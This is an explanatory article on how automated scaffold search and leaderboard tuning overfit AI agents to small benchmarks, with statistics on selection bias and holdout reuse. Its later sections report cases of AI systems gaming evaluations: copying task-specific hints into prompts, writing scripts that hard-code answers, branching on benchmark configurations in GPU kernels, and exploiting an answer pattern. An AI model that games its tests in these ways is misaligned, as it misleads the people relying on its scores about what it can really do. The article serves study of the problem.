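# Overfitting to the benchmark in automatically discovered agents and leaderboard-tuned human scaffolds

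## Agents, scaffolds and the two ways of improving them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a code repository or configuring a server from the command line. Its base model is the language model itself, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Its scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a harness, is everything else: the prompts, the tools the model can call, the memory of earlier steps and the control code that connects them. A developer can improve an agent by training a better base model or, usually for far less money, by rewriting the scaffold and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

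Engineers have always done that rewriting by hand, and since about 2024 researchers have also let programs search for better scaffolds. In practice, both groups judge whether a change helped by the scaffold's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. After many revisions against the same tasks, a scaffold may have become good at those tasks rather than at the kind of work they represent, which is usually called overfitting.

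### One task, from instruction to test

One task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, comes from a small bug that was reported and fixed in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username ending in a newline was accepted. A developer fixed this by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

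An agent gets the text of the report and a copy of the repository from before the fix. In a typical run, the scaffold puts the report into a prompt with instructions on how to issue commands. The model outputs a command, probably a search for the name of the validator. The scaffold executes it in an isolated container and adds the output to the conversation. The model then issues a command to open the file that the search found, and the loop continues until the model has edited the two lines and signals that it is done. The scaffold then collects the changes as a patch. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the record of every command and output in it is called a trace.

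According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes with tests that fail on the broken code and pass once the bug is fixed, plus regression tests that pass before and after the fix and catch damage elsewhere. The model isn't shown any of these tests. A grading program automatically applies the patch and runs them all, and the task counts as solved only if every test passes.

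The loop in this example, where the model picks a command, sees the output and picks again, is the most common design. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found that seven mainly rely on this loop. Agentless instead follows a fixed pipeline that locates the relevant code, has the model write 20 candidate patches by default, and chooses one by majority vote. Moatless Tools runs a tree search like those used in game-playing programs. The scaffolds also differ in how many tools they give the model, from 0 to 37.

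The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs because an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A single attempt can involve writing many solutions, as in Agentless, where the model writes many patches but the score is still pass@1 because only one is submitted. *Putting It All into Context* (2025) also reports pass@8, which counts a task as solved if any of eight sampled patches solves it and is therefore at least as high as pass@1.

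### Three benchmarks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 Python repositories and filtered them down to 2,294 tasks. The best model tested solved 1.96%. SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 fairly self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 that OpenAI picked in 2024 after engineers had checked 1,699 tasks for faulty tests and vague descriptions. Scores on Verified have since passed 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them, partly because many tasks had flawed tests and partly because of contamination, meaning that benchmark tasks or answers had ended up in the base models' training data. In one of OpenAI's examples, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for the username bug from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set.

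Terminal-Bench covers work at the Linux command line, from building a kernel to analysing scientific data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of that version, found defects in 28 of them, which version 2.1 repairs. The Terminal-Bench team also supplies a neutral baseline called Terminus, a deliberately plain scaffold whose only tool is a terminal window that the model types into.

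ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the scoring compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number a capable human needed. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 harder ones private.

### Same base model, different scaffold

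How much does the scaffold matter if the base model stays the same? Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, collected public results on SWE-bench Verified and grouped them by model. These are the lowest and highest scores for five of the models, leaving out the model vendors' own closed scaffolds:

| Base model | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
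| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent + tools) | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent + tools) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

Guo and colleagues warn that this is a compilation, not a controlled experiment, since model versions, reasoning settings and retry budgets differ between entries. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet row, for example, the lowest entry is dated June 2024 and seems to use an earlier release of the model than the October version most of the others use. Without that entry, the gap shrinks from 20 points to under 5.

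Scaffolds can still matter when models are good, though they may matter less on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5 does almost as well there in mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, as in the much larger OpenHands. Among the 20 base models with at least three scaffolds on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between the best and the worst scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports 62.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a new scaffold, 18.5 points above SWE-agent.

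Part of the effect comes from speed. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to Terminus 2 lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. Terminus 2 was running out of time on tasks the model could do. The strongest models lose less. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

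A total score also doesn't show which tasks an agent solved. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source scaffolds on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, all with GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 of these were solved by every scaffold. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about current agents. Hao and colleagues treat the 37 tasks that the best scaffold missed and another solved as room for better scaffold design. This probably overestimates the room, because results vary between runs, and five runs of one scaffold would also together solve more tasks than any single run does.

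The pattern also holds for models newer than GPT-4o. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) ran three recent models in three scaffolds each on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solvable in at least one scaffold. The agents also behaved differently across scaffolds. Opus 4.5 opened files as images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, a difference that random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain.

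### Two loops

Changing the scaffold can therefore raise an agent's score. The automated method starts from a seed scaffold, often a very simple one, and uses an optimizer, a program or agent that proposes new scaffolds. The result is called a discovered scaffold. Hao and colleagues describe a typical version. They first set aside about 20 tasks per domain for development, and the agent attempts a batch of four. The optimizer, in their case Claude Opus 4.5, reads the traces, logs and test results, works out why each attempt succeeded or failed, and drafts an edit to the prompt, the tools or the memory. It then merges the drafts, dropping whatever seems specific to a single task, and the agent continues with the revised scaffold. Other systems, such as Meta Agent Search from 2024, put more weight on the score. They run each candidate on a set of tasks and base further proposals on the high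 scorers.

An engineer with a hand-built scaffold does much the same. The engineer runs the agent on the benchmark, reads the traces of the failures, guesses at the cause, changes a prompt or a tool, runs the agent again, and keeps the change if the score goes up. When the result looks good enough, the engineer submits it to a public leaderboard, where competitors see it and start on their own next version. According to Terminal-Bench's *News* page, the company Warp took first place in June 2025 with 52%. By September 2026, the top entry listed for version 2.1 by Harbor, the benchmark's current host, had scored 87.4%, though better base models account for much of the increase.

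According to Guo and colleagues, Terminal-Bench requires five rollouts per task, forbids changes to time or hardware limits, and penalizes agents that fetch solutions from the internet. These rules apply to the submitted run and don't cover how many versions someone tried beforehand.

Both loops are searches guided by a score, and a little notation makes it clear what that involves. Write s(A, t) for the chance that scaffold A, with the base model fixed, solves task t. What everybody wants is a scaffold with a high average over the whole domain D of tasks that might come up:

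V(A) = E[s(A, t)], with t drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this. What the optimizer and the engineer can both compute is an estimate of the average over the n tasks they have at hand:

V̂(A) = (1/n) · Σ s(A, tᵢ).

Overfitting occurs when V̂ rises but V rises less or not at all. Keeping the best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winner is, because its score is partly luck (selection bias).

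Two edits from Hao and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell general improvements from benchmark-specific ones. On data-science tasks, agents often judged a statistical model by its accuracy on its own training data, so the first edit added a rule to set some data aside for checking, which is sound practice anywhere. On SWE-bench, agents often committed their changes to version control before submitting, which left the grader with an empty patch. The second edit added a check before submission and raised the pass rate by more than 2 percentage points. This gain is also real, but it seems to come from how the benchmark collects answers, and a developer working on an actual repository might not benefit.

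### What has a winning score shown?

Whether a score is an unbiased estimate of V depends on how its tasks were used during development. The search set consists of the tasks whose scores or traces guided changes to the scaffold, whether a person or a machine made those changes. A validation set is used only to choose among finished candidates. A held-out test set is used for neither design nor selection. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for testing, balanced by difficulty, and the search uses only the 36.

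Whether a task belongs to the search set depends on how people used it, regardless of its label. If an engineer spends months reading failures on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, then all 89 are that engineer's search set, and the leaderboard score is measured on that set.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran a small test of whether this kind of tuning carries over to new games. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with one of the hand-built scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concludes that such scaffolds do not carry over to unseen games. However, neither game is among the three named targets, so the scaffold seems to have carried over to one new game but not the other.

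In a comparison from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 76.4% in Meta-Harness, which searches over scaffolds automatically, and 58.0% in Claude Code, which Anthropic's engineers built for general use. The search may have found a better way to run an agent in general, or only a better way to run one on these 89 tasks. Meta-Harness may also have used more computation on each task, or Claude Code's engineers may have tuned their scaffold less, or to something else. It is therefore unclear what a discovered scaffold's higher score shows when the benchmark shaped that scaffold, the hand-built one, or both.

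## Why choosing by score inflates the score

The luck in a winning score comes partly from the rollouts and partly from which tasks the benchmark contains, and these need different remedies. To separate them, let y(A, t) be 1 if one rollout of scaffold A solves task t, and 0 if it fails. The true score V(A) is then the average of y over tasks and rollouts together:

V(A) = E[y(A, t)], with t drawn from D and a fresh rollout each time.

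Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the goal of their automated search in the same form. What a benchmark run delivers is M(A), the share of successes among K rollouts on each of n tasks. Its error has two parts:

M(A) − V(A) = [M(A) − V̂(A)] + [V̂(A) − V(A)]

Here V̂(A) is the score that A would get on these n tasks with unlimited rollouts. The first bracket is how much luck in the rollouts raised or lowered A's score, and the second is how much better A does on these tasks than across the whole domain. If someone wrote A without looking at the tasks, both brackets are zero on average. If A was chosen because it scored highest on those tasks, both tend to be positive, and they can grow when a search reuses the same tasks over many rounds.

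### Lucky rollouts

As an invented example, suppose a scaffold is run on a benchmark with 89 tasks, the same number as Terminal-Bench 2.0. It has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks, and it either always solves or always fails each of the others. The number of tasks it solves in a run then has a variance of 30 × ¼ = 7.5, so the standard deviation is √7.5 ≈ 2.7 tasks, or 3.1 percentage points.

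Suppose an optimizer writes 60 candidates, roughly the number in a typical Meta-Harness run, and none of its edits makes any difference. All 60 have the same true score, and each gets one rollout per task. The highest of 60 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 3.1 points, so the winner will look about 7 points better than it is. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for 4 to 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. An engineer who compares four versions by hand should therefore expect the best score to be about 3 points too high, and with 1,000 candidates it would be about 10 points too high.

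In a real search some candidates are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average overstatement for that case:

overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the factor above, e is the standard deviation of each candidate's own measurement error, and s is the spread of the true scores. With s = 0 this is the κ · e of the example. If s and e are both 3.1 points, the winner measures about 10 points above the average candidate and really is about 5 points above it. Choosing the top scorer was sensible in that case, but its score is still wrong by 5 points.

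The 3 points of noise in the example are realistic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. With 500 tasks and the same share of coin flips, the example would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so if anything it slightly understates the noise. Noise is larger on smaller sets. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) ran one frozen scaffold ten times on the same 20 games of ARC-AGI-3 and got a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

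Running five rollouts per task divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers the expected inflation in the example from 7 points to about 3. Small gains still take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

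### Fit to the tasks at hand

More rollouts shrink only the first bracket. Suppose that rollouts involve no luck, and that each of the 60 candidates is a different edit to the seed scaffold. Across the whole domain, each edit fixes 5% of tasks and breaks another 5%, so every candidate is exactly as good as the seed. In a sample of 89 tasks, however, the numbers of fixed and broken tasks are rarely equal. The difference between a candidate's score and the seed's has a standard deviation of √(0.1/89), or 3.4 points, and the best of the 60 candidates scores almost 8 points higher than the seed.

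This lead will persist however many times the agents are rerun, because the winner really is better at these 89 tasks. A careful researcher who reran the comparison a hundred times would conclude that the gain was solid, and only testing on different tasks could show otherwise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of variance in a score:

variance of M = (variance of s across tasks + average rollout variance / K) / n

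If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the rollout variance is 1/6. A second rollout per task then removes a third of the total variance, four rollouts remove half, and unlimited rollouts remove two thirds. The remaining third comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from sampling answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. This is a good reason to repeat runs, but a search that has averaged away the rollout noise can still exploit the fit to particular tasks.

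### How many tasks a 3-point gain needs

When two scaffolds run on the same tasks, it is best to compare them task by task, because hard tasks are usually hard for both. Miller gives the number of tasks that such a paired comparison needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two scaffolds' chances of success. The σ² terms are the average rollout variances, and the K terms are the numbers of rollouts per task. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

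In Miller's example, rollouts add no noise, ω² is 1/9, and δ is 0.03. The answer is 969 tasks. (Miller gets 1/9 by assuming evenly spread chances of success with a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems. That correlation actually gives 1/12, and about 730 tasks, but the order of magnitude stands.) The next table puts the two illustrations from above into the formula, with ω² = 0.1 and a third of the tasks as coin flips:

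| Rollouts per task | Tasks needed to detect 3 points | Smallest detectable difference on 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,340 | 15.4 points |
| 5 | about 1,170 | 10.9 points |
| Unlimited | about 870 | 9.4 points |

So 89 tasks are too few to show reliably whether one scaffold is 3 points better than another across the domain, however often both are run. Detecting that gap would take fewer tasks if the two scaffolds differed on a smaller share of them, since ω² would be smaller.

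The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. The tasks in SWE-bench come from only 12 repositories, and results on tasks from the same repository are probably somewhat correlated. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The formula also assumes that both scaffolds were chosen before anyone saw their results on these tasks, so for the winner of a search, it holds only on tasks that the search did not use.

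### Returning to the same tasks

The 60 candidates in the illustrations did not depend on each other's results. If k candidates are fixed before being tested on n tasks, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that any score is off by more than ε at 2k · exp(−2ε²n). The likely error then grows only with √(log k / n), so a moderately large set of tasks is enough to test very many candidates. In an actual search, whoever writes candidate 30 has seen how the first 29 did. Candidate 30 therefore depends on the tasks, and the bound no longer applies. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

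*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a machine learning competition with hidden yes/no answers. The attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. Each kept list beat 50% by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list is still right only half the time on fresh questions, but its score beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden answers. This is far faster than the √(log k / n) growth from choosing the best single list.

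An honest analyst can also get an inflated score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples, and 10,000 attributes that are pure noise. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in both sets and combines the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy is 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy is 50%. An engineer follows much the same procedure when they keep every prompt tweak that seemed to help and then score the combination on the same tasks.

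Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model (an open-weight model from Alibaba) writes four new versions of its instruction for a classification or maths task. The loop keeps the best version if it beats the current one on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang measured its real accuracy on 600 other items. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The loops did worst when they started from an already good instruction. With 16 items, the selection score then rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

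The errors did not simply add up from round to round, though. When luck has raised the current version's score, a new version has to beat that inflated score, so the loop is less likely to accept a version that was only lucky, but also less likely to accept a real improvement. Hu and Tang suggest that this explains why later acceptances overstated their gains by less than their model predicts, but they did not isolate the cause.

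A score can also be inflated when the gain is real. When the prompt optimizer GEPA used 16 validation items on a question-classification task, its reported improvement was 38.8 points and its real improvement was 19.2. With 256 items, the real improvement was about the same and the reported figure was far more accurate. Hu and Tang's experiments all concern instructions for short tasks, not agents, but they expect the extra noise of agent rollouts to make the overstatement larger, other things being equal. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), a separate study of prompt and program search, likewise found that the best score on the search data overstates performance more as the search tries more candidates.

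### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the known remedies limit what the test set reveals. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training set. For each candidate, the algorithm then

1. computes the average score on the training set and on the held-out set;
2. returns the training score if the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, so that the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree;
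3. otherwise returns the held-out score with noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget;
4. stops answering when the budget is used up.

The noise limits the influence of any single held-out example on an answer, so the answers reveal little about particular examples. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation with pure noise, the reusable holdout stopped the analyst from building a classifier that looked better than chance.

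The Ladder is simpler and has a weaker guarantee, which covers the best score but not the score of every submission. A leaderboard that uses it compares each submission with the best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that step. If not, it repeats the old best score, and the submitter learns only that the attempt fell short. There can only be as many improvements as there are steps between the worst and best possible scores, so a short message could describe everything the leaderboard has revealed. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays close to the true score of the best submission, with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the submitter uses. They also reran the 1,785 valid submissions to a photo-rating competition through the Ladder, and the differences from the original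 ranking were not statistically significant, so the loss of detail seems to matter little.

Both guarantees are too weak to be of much use for a benchmark with 89 tasks. With 60 submissions, the Ladder's error term is 46 points before any constants. For Thresholdout with a tolerance of 5 points, the corresponding term requires about 2,800 tasks. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also shows that the number of examples needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant has. Both mechanisms work only if all access to the test tasks goes through them, so an optimizer or engineer who can run the benchmark locally and read the traces bypasses them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that improve themselves. Its method reveals only whether each edit was accepted and spreads the allowed error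 over every possible history of these decisions.

### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

Despite all this, the standard benchmarks of machine learning are still useful after years of reuse by thousands of people. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

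But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newer model's lead grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. If years of tuning on the old test set had produced that lead, it should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting through reuse of the test set is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Similarly, a scaffold's lower score on new tasks doesn't by itself prove overfitting. Whether it keeps its lead over another scaffold on those tasks is better evidence.

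*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder examples by using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which usually splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In most competitions the two scores agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions, the public score was sometimes too high, but typically by about a point or less.

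One explanation for why so little went wrong, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Another is that successful models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that image classifiers make largely the same mistakes, so trying a hundred of them creates far fewer chances for a lucky score than a hundred independent attempts would. Theory can overstate the problem for ordinary model selection too. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated model selection on 58 datasets. After 80 candidates, the one picked by test score scored 0.27 points higher than the one a validation set would have picked, while the formula for independent candidates allowed 1.30. Part of that difference arises because the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

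### Why agents may be different

These results are reassuring about large test sets and fixed classifiers, but agent benchmarks are much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. Public and private scores did diverge in some competitions, including one with a public test set of 90 examples, almost exactly the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and one with about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these competitions as outliers, which is fair for Kaggle, but test sets of these sizes are normal for agents.

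Similarity among candidates also limits this inflation less for agents than for image classifiers. Two nearly identical classifiers give nearly identical answers, so chance raises or lowers their scores together. Nearly identical scaffolds can still get different scores by chance, because each rollout is sampled anew. The 7-point inflation in the first illustration would occur even if all the candidates were identical.

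The amount of feedback differs even more. One score on 89 tasks has 90 possible values, or about 6.5 bits, so 60 such scores carry fewer than 400 bits. The optimizer in Meta-Harness instead reads full traces, up to 10 million tokens from a single evaluation. Dwork and colleagues prove that revealing b bits about a dataset can multiply the risk of a false result by up to 2^b. With traces, b is so large that this bound no longer limits the risk. The search won't necessarily overfit, because traces also show why a rollout failed. An optimizer needs that information to make a repair that works elsewhere, and can't get it from a score alone.

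*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that a moderate increase in feedback is enough to weaken the Ladder explanation. If a benchmark reports several criteria and users can weight them as they like, many more submissions can rank first under some weighting, and each of these reveals something about the test set. In the worst case, the required test set size grows with √k instead of log k once the number of criteria is of order log k.

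Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with random rules that assign each question to one of two models, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one setting, the attacker saw the per-task results of each submission unless an earlier one had done at least as well on every task. In the other, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. With the per-task results, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% with the overall score. The attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

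Finally, a scaffold is a program, so it can store facts about individual tasks, such as a rule that applies to a single task or a hint about a package that only one task needs. Tuning an image classifier mostly means choosing an architecture, a learning rate and a few dozen other settings, which can't store the answer for a particular image. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that language models searching for high-scoring programs wrote code that recognizes the benchmark's test configurations, even though no prompt encouraged cheating. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, argue that coding models prefer coherent algorithms to brittle, hard-coded solutions, which should favour scaffolds that work on other tasks.

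*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested how much information a search takes from its benchmark. One agent develops a machine learning model with feedback from a validation set and condenses its winning strategy into a short prompt. A second agent then has to rebuild the model from that prompt alone. If the rebuilt model performs equally well, the prompt must contain everything useful that the first agent learned from the validation set, which leaves little room for overfitting. The winning strategies could be compressed in this way. However, the same agents could be steered into overfitting when they had access to the validation data itself, and an optimizer that reads the traces of its search set has similar access.

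## What automated search picks up from its benchmark

An optimizer that reads traces can copy details from them into the scaffold. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran the prompt optimizer GEPA on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. GEPA expanded the system prompt from 5 lines to 103, and much of the new text consists of lessons about three tasks, each listed by name. The lesson for `configure-git-webserver` begins with an instruction to read the checking script `/tests/verify.sh`, then mentions an earlier attempt that ended in a 404 error and gives `/var/www/html/hello.html` as the usual location of the required page.

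Notes like these help with one task and hardly anywhere else. Other changes fit a benchmark in less obvious ways, and some are ordinary repairs that would help almost any agent. All of them help the agent pass the tasks, unlike exploits of the scorer. *JustGoal* (2026) cites one such exploit, a GPU program that returned its input unchanged for the known test shapes and so appeared to run 374 times faster.

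### Facts about particular tasks

Hard-coding can go much further than a few notes in a prompt. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, or builders, built complete agents from written requirements. Each builder could test its agent on two example cases, and the finished agent was then tested on six held-out cases. One builder, Qwen3.6, was asked for an agent that analyses databases and delivered a single 2,073-line script that never calls a language model. The script looks for phrases from the two example requests, such as "recognized net sales", and runs database queries written for those requests. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and finished at 96. It failed all six held-out cases, five of them after a hundredth of a second, because the request matched neither example.

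Two DeepSeek models did something milder on PinchBench, a benchmark of office tasks such as summarizing meetings and analysing logs. They wrote playbooks for the categories of task they had seen and added keyword rules to choose between them. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the development tasks but fell by 15.2 and 15.1 on held-out tasks. In the run with the smaller gain, the score on one meeting summary dropped from 97 to 0 during development, and the score on a spreadsheet task dropped from 99 to 5. The selection rule still kept that version because the average went up.

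Facts about the tasks don't have to come from the search set. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimizer, to search for scaffolds for small models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. For a base model with 0.8 billion parameters, the scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines of code. The final scaffold includes a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and rules such as using the fridge whenever the instruction contains "cool". It completes every search task without calling the base model.

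The ALFWorld scaffolds also did almost perfectly on held-out tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had deliberately kept several task types out of the search set. They suggest that Opus 4.8 had already learned about this well-known benchmark in training. If so, the contamination came through the optimizer, and using a base model with clean training data would not prevent it.

### Branches for the measured configurations

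The best-documented cases of code that recognizes its test conditions come from a neighbouring field, the optimization of GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Víctor Gallego had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 try to speed up kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model saw the task description, the current best version, and the latest results on a few configurations, usually three, such as different input sizes. The new version replaced the old one if it was correct and scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the best version once on a configuration that the search had not used.

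The searches produced 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the seed on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of them gave wrong results or failed to beat the seed by 5%. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, and the task descriptions required the code to work for any configuration.

One of the 16 winners computes a step of a cryptographic protocol that depends on a number d. In all the measured configurations, d was 2. Opus 4.7 added a branch of this form:

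```
if (d == 2) { /* hand-tuned code */ }
else        { /* slower general code */ }
```

The kernel ran at 8.14 times the seed's speed on the measured configurations but at 0.90 times the seed's speed on the held-out one, where d was 3. In its explanation, the model called d = 2 "the benchmark case". The task description prohibited hardcoding such values, and the kernel complies because it reads d at runtime before branching on it. GPT-5.5 wrote a similar branch on the input size of a Fourier transform, which made the transform 2.95 times as fast as the seed on the measured sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out one.

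Gallego used a language model to examine all 16 failures, then checked the model's verdicts. Nine winners had code tuned to the measured configurations, mostly through branches like the one above. Two had errors in code that the measured configurations never reached, and three relied on statistical features of the measured inputs. The remaining two were harmless because hardware limits meant no kernel could have been much faster on the held-out configuration. In total, 14 of 53 (26%) showed some kind of overfitting. A second model that hadn't seen the first verdicts agreed on the exact category in 15 of 21 cases, so the breakdown by category is less reliable than the total.

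The 26% also leaves out four winners that passed the final test with the help of a branch written for the held-out configuration, which three task descriptions had named by mistake. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the disclosure. Four winners again had such a branch when the configuration was disclosed, but the same four pairings of task and model produced none when it wasn't. In one pairing, held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the seed's with the disclosure to 0.68 times without it.

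These percentages shouldn't be applied to agents, because the study used one type of chip and one search per task and model, and a kernel has no language model inside it whose behaviour varies from run to run. But a scaffold search uses the same loop and creates the same incentive to ignore unmeasured cases, since time spent on them doesn't raise the score.

### Formats, limits and habits

A scaffold can also fit the form of a benchmark without storing anything about a particular task. LiveMath is a set of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions that Ding and colleagues used for search, one option says that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer in all 21.

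Three search systems found this independently. Meta-Harness wrote code that picks the option by matching its text. SkillOpt, which edits a file of written instructions, made the option the default choice. AHE, which revises prompts, tools and memory, added an instruction to select it without solving the problem. The held-out questions have the same pattern. With the scaffold from Meta-Harness, the 0.8-billion-parameter model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had this option and 22 of the 71 that didn't.

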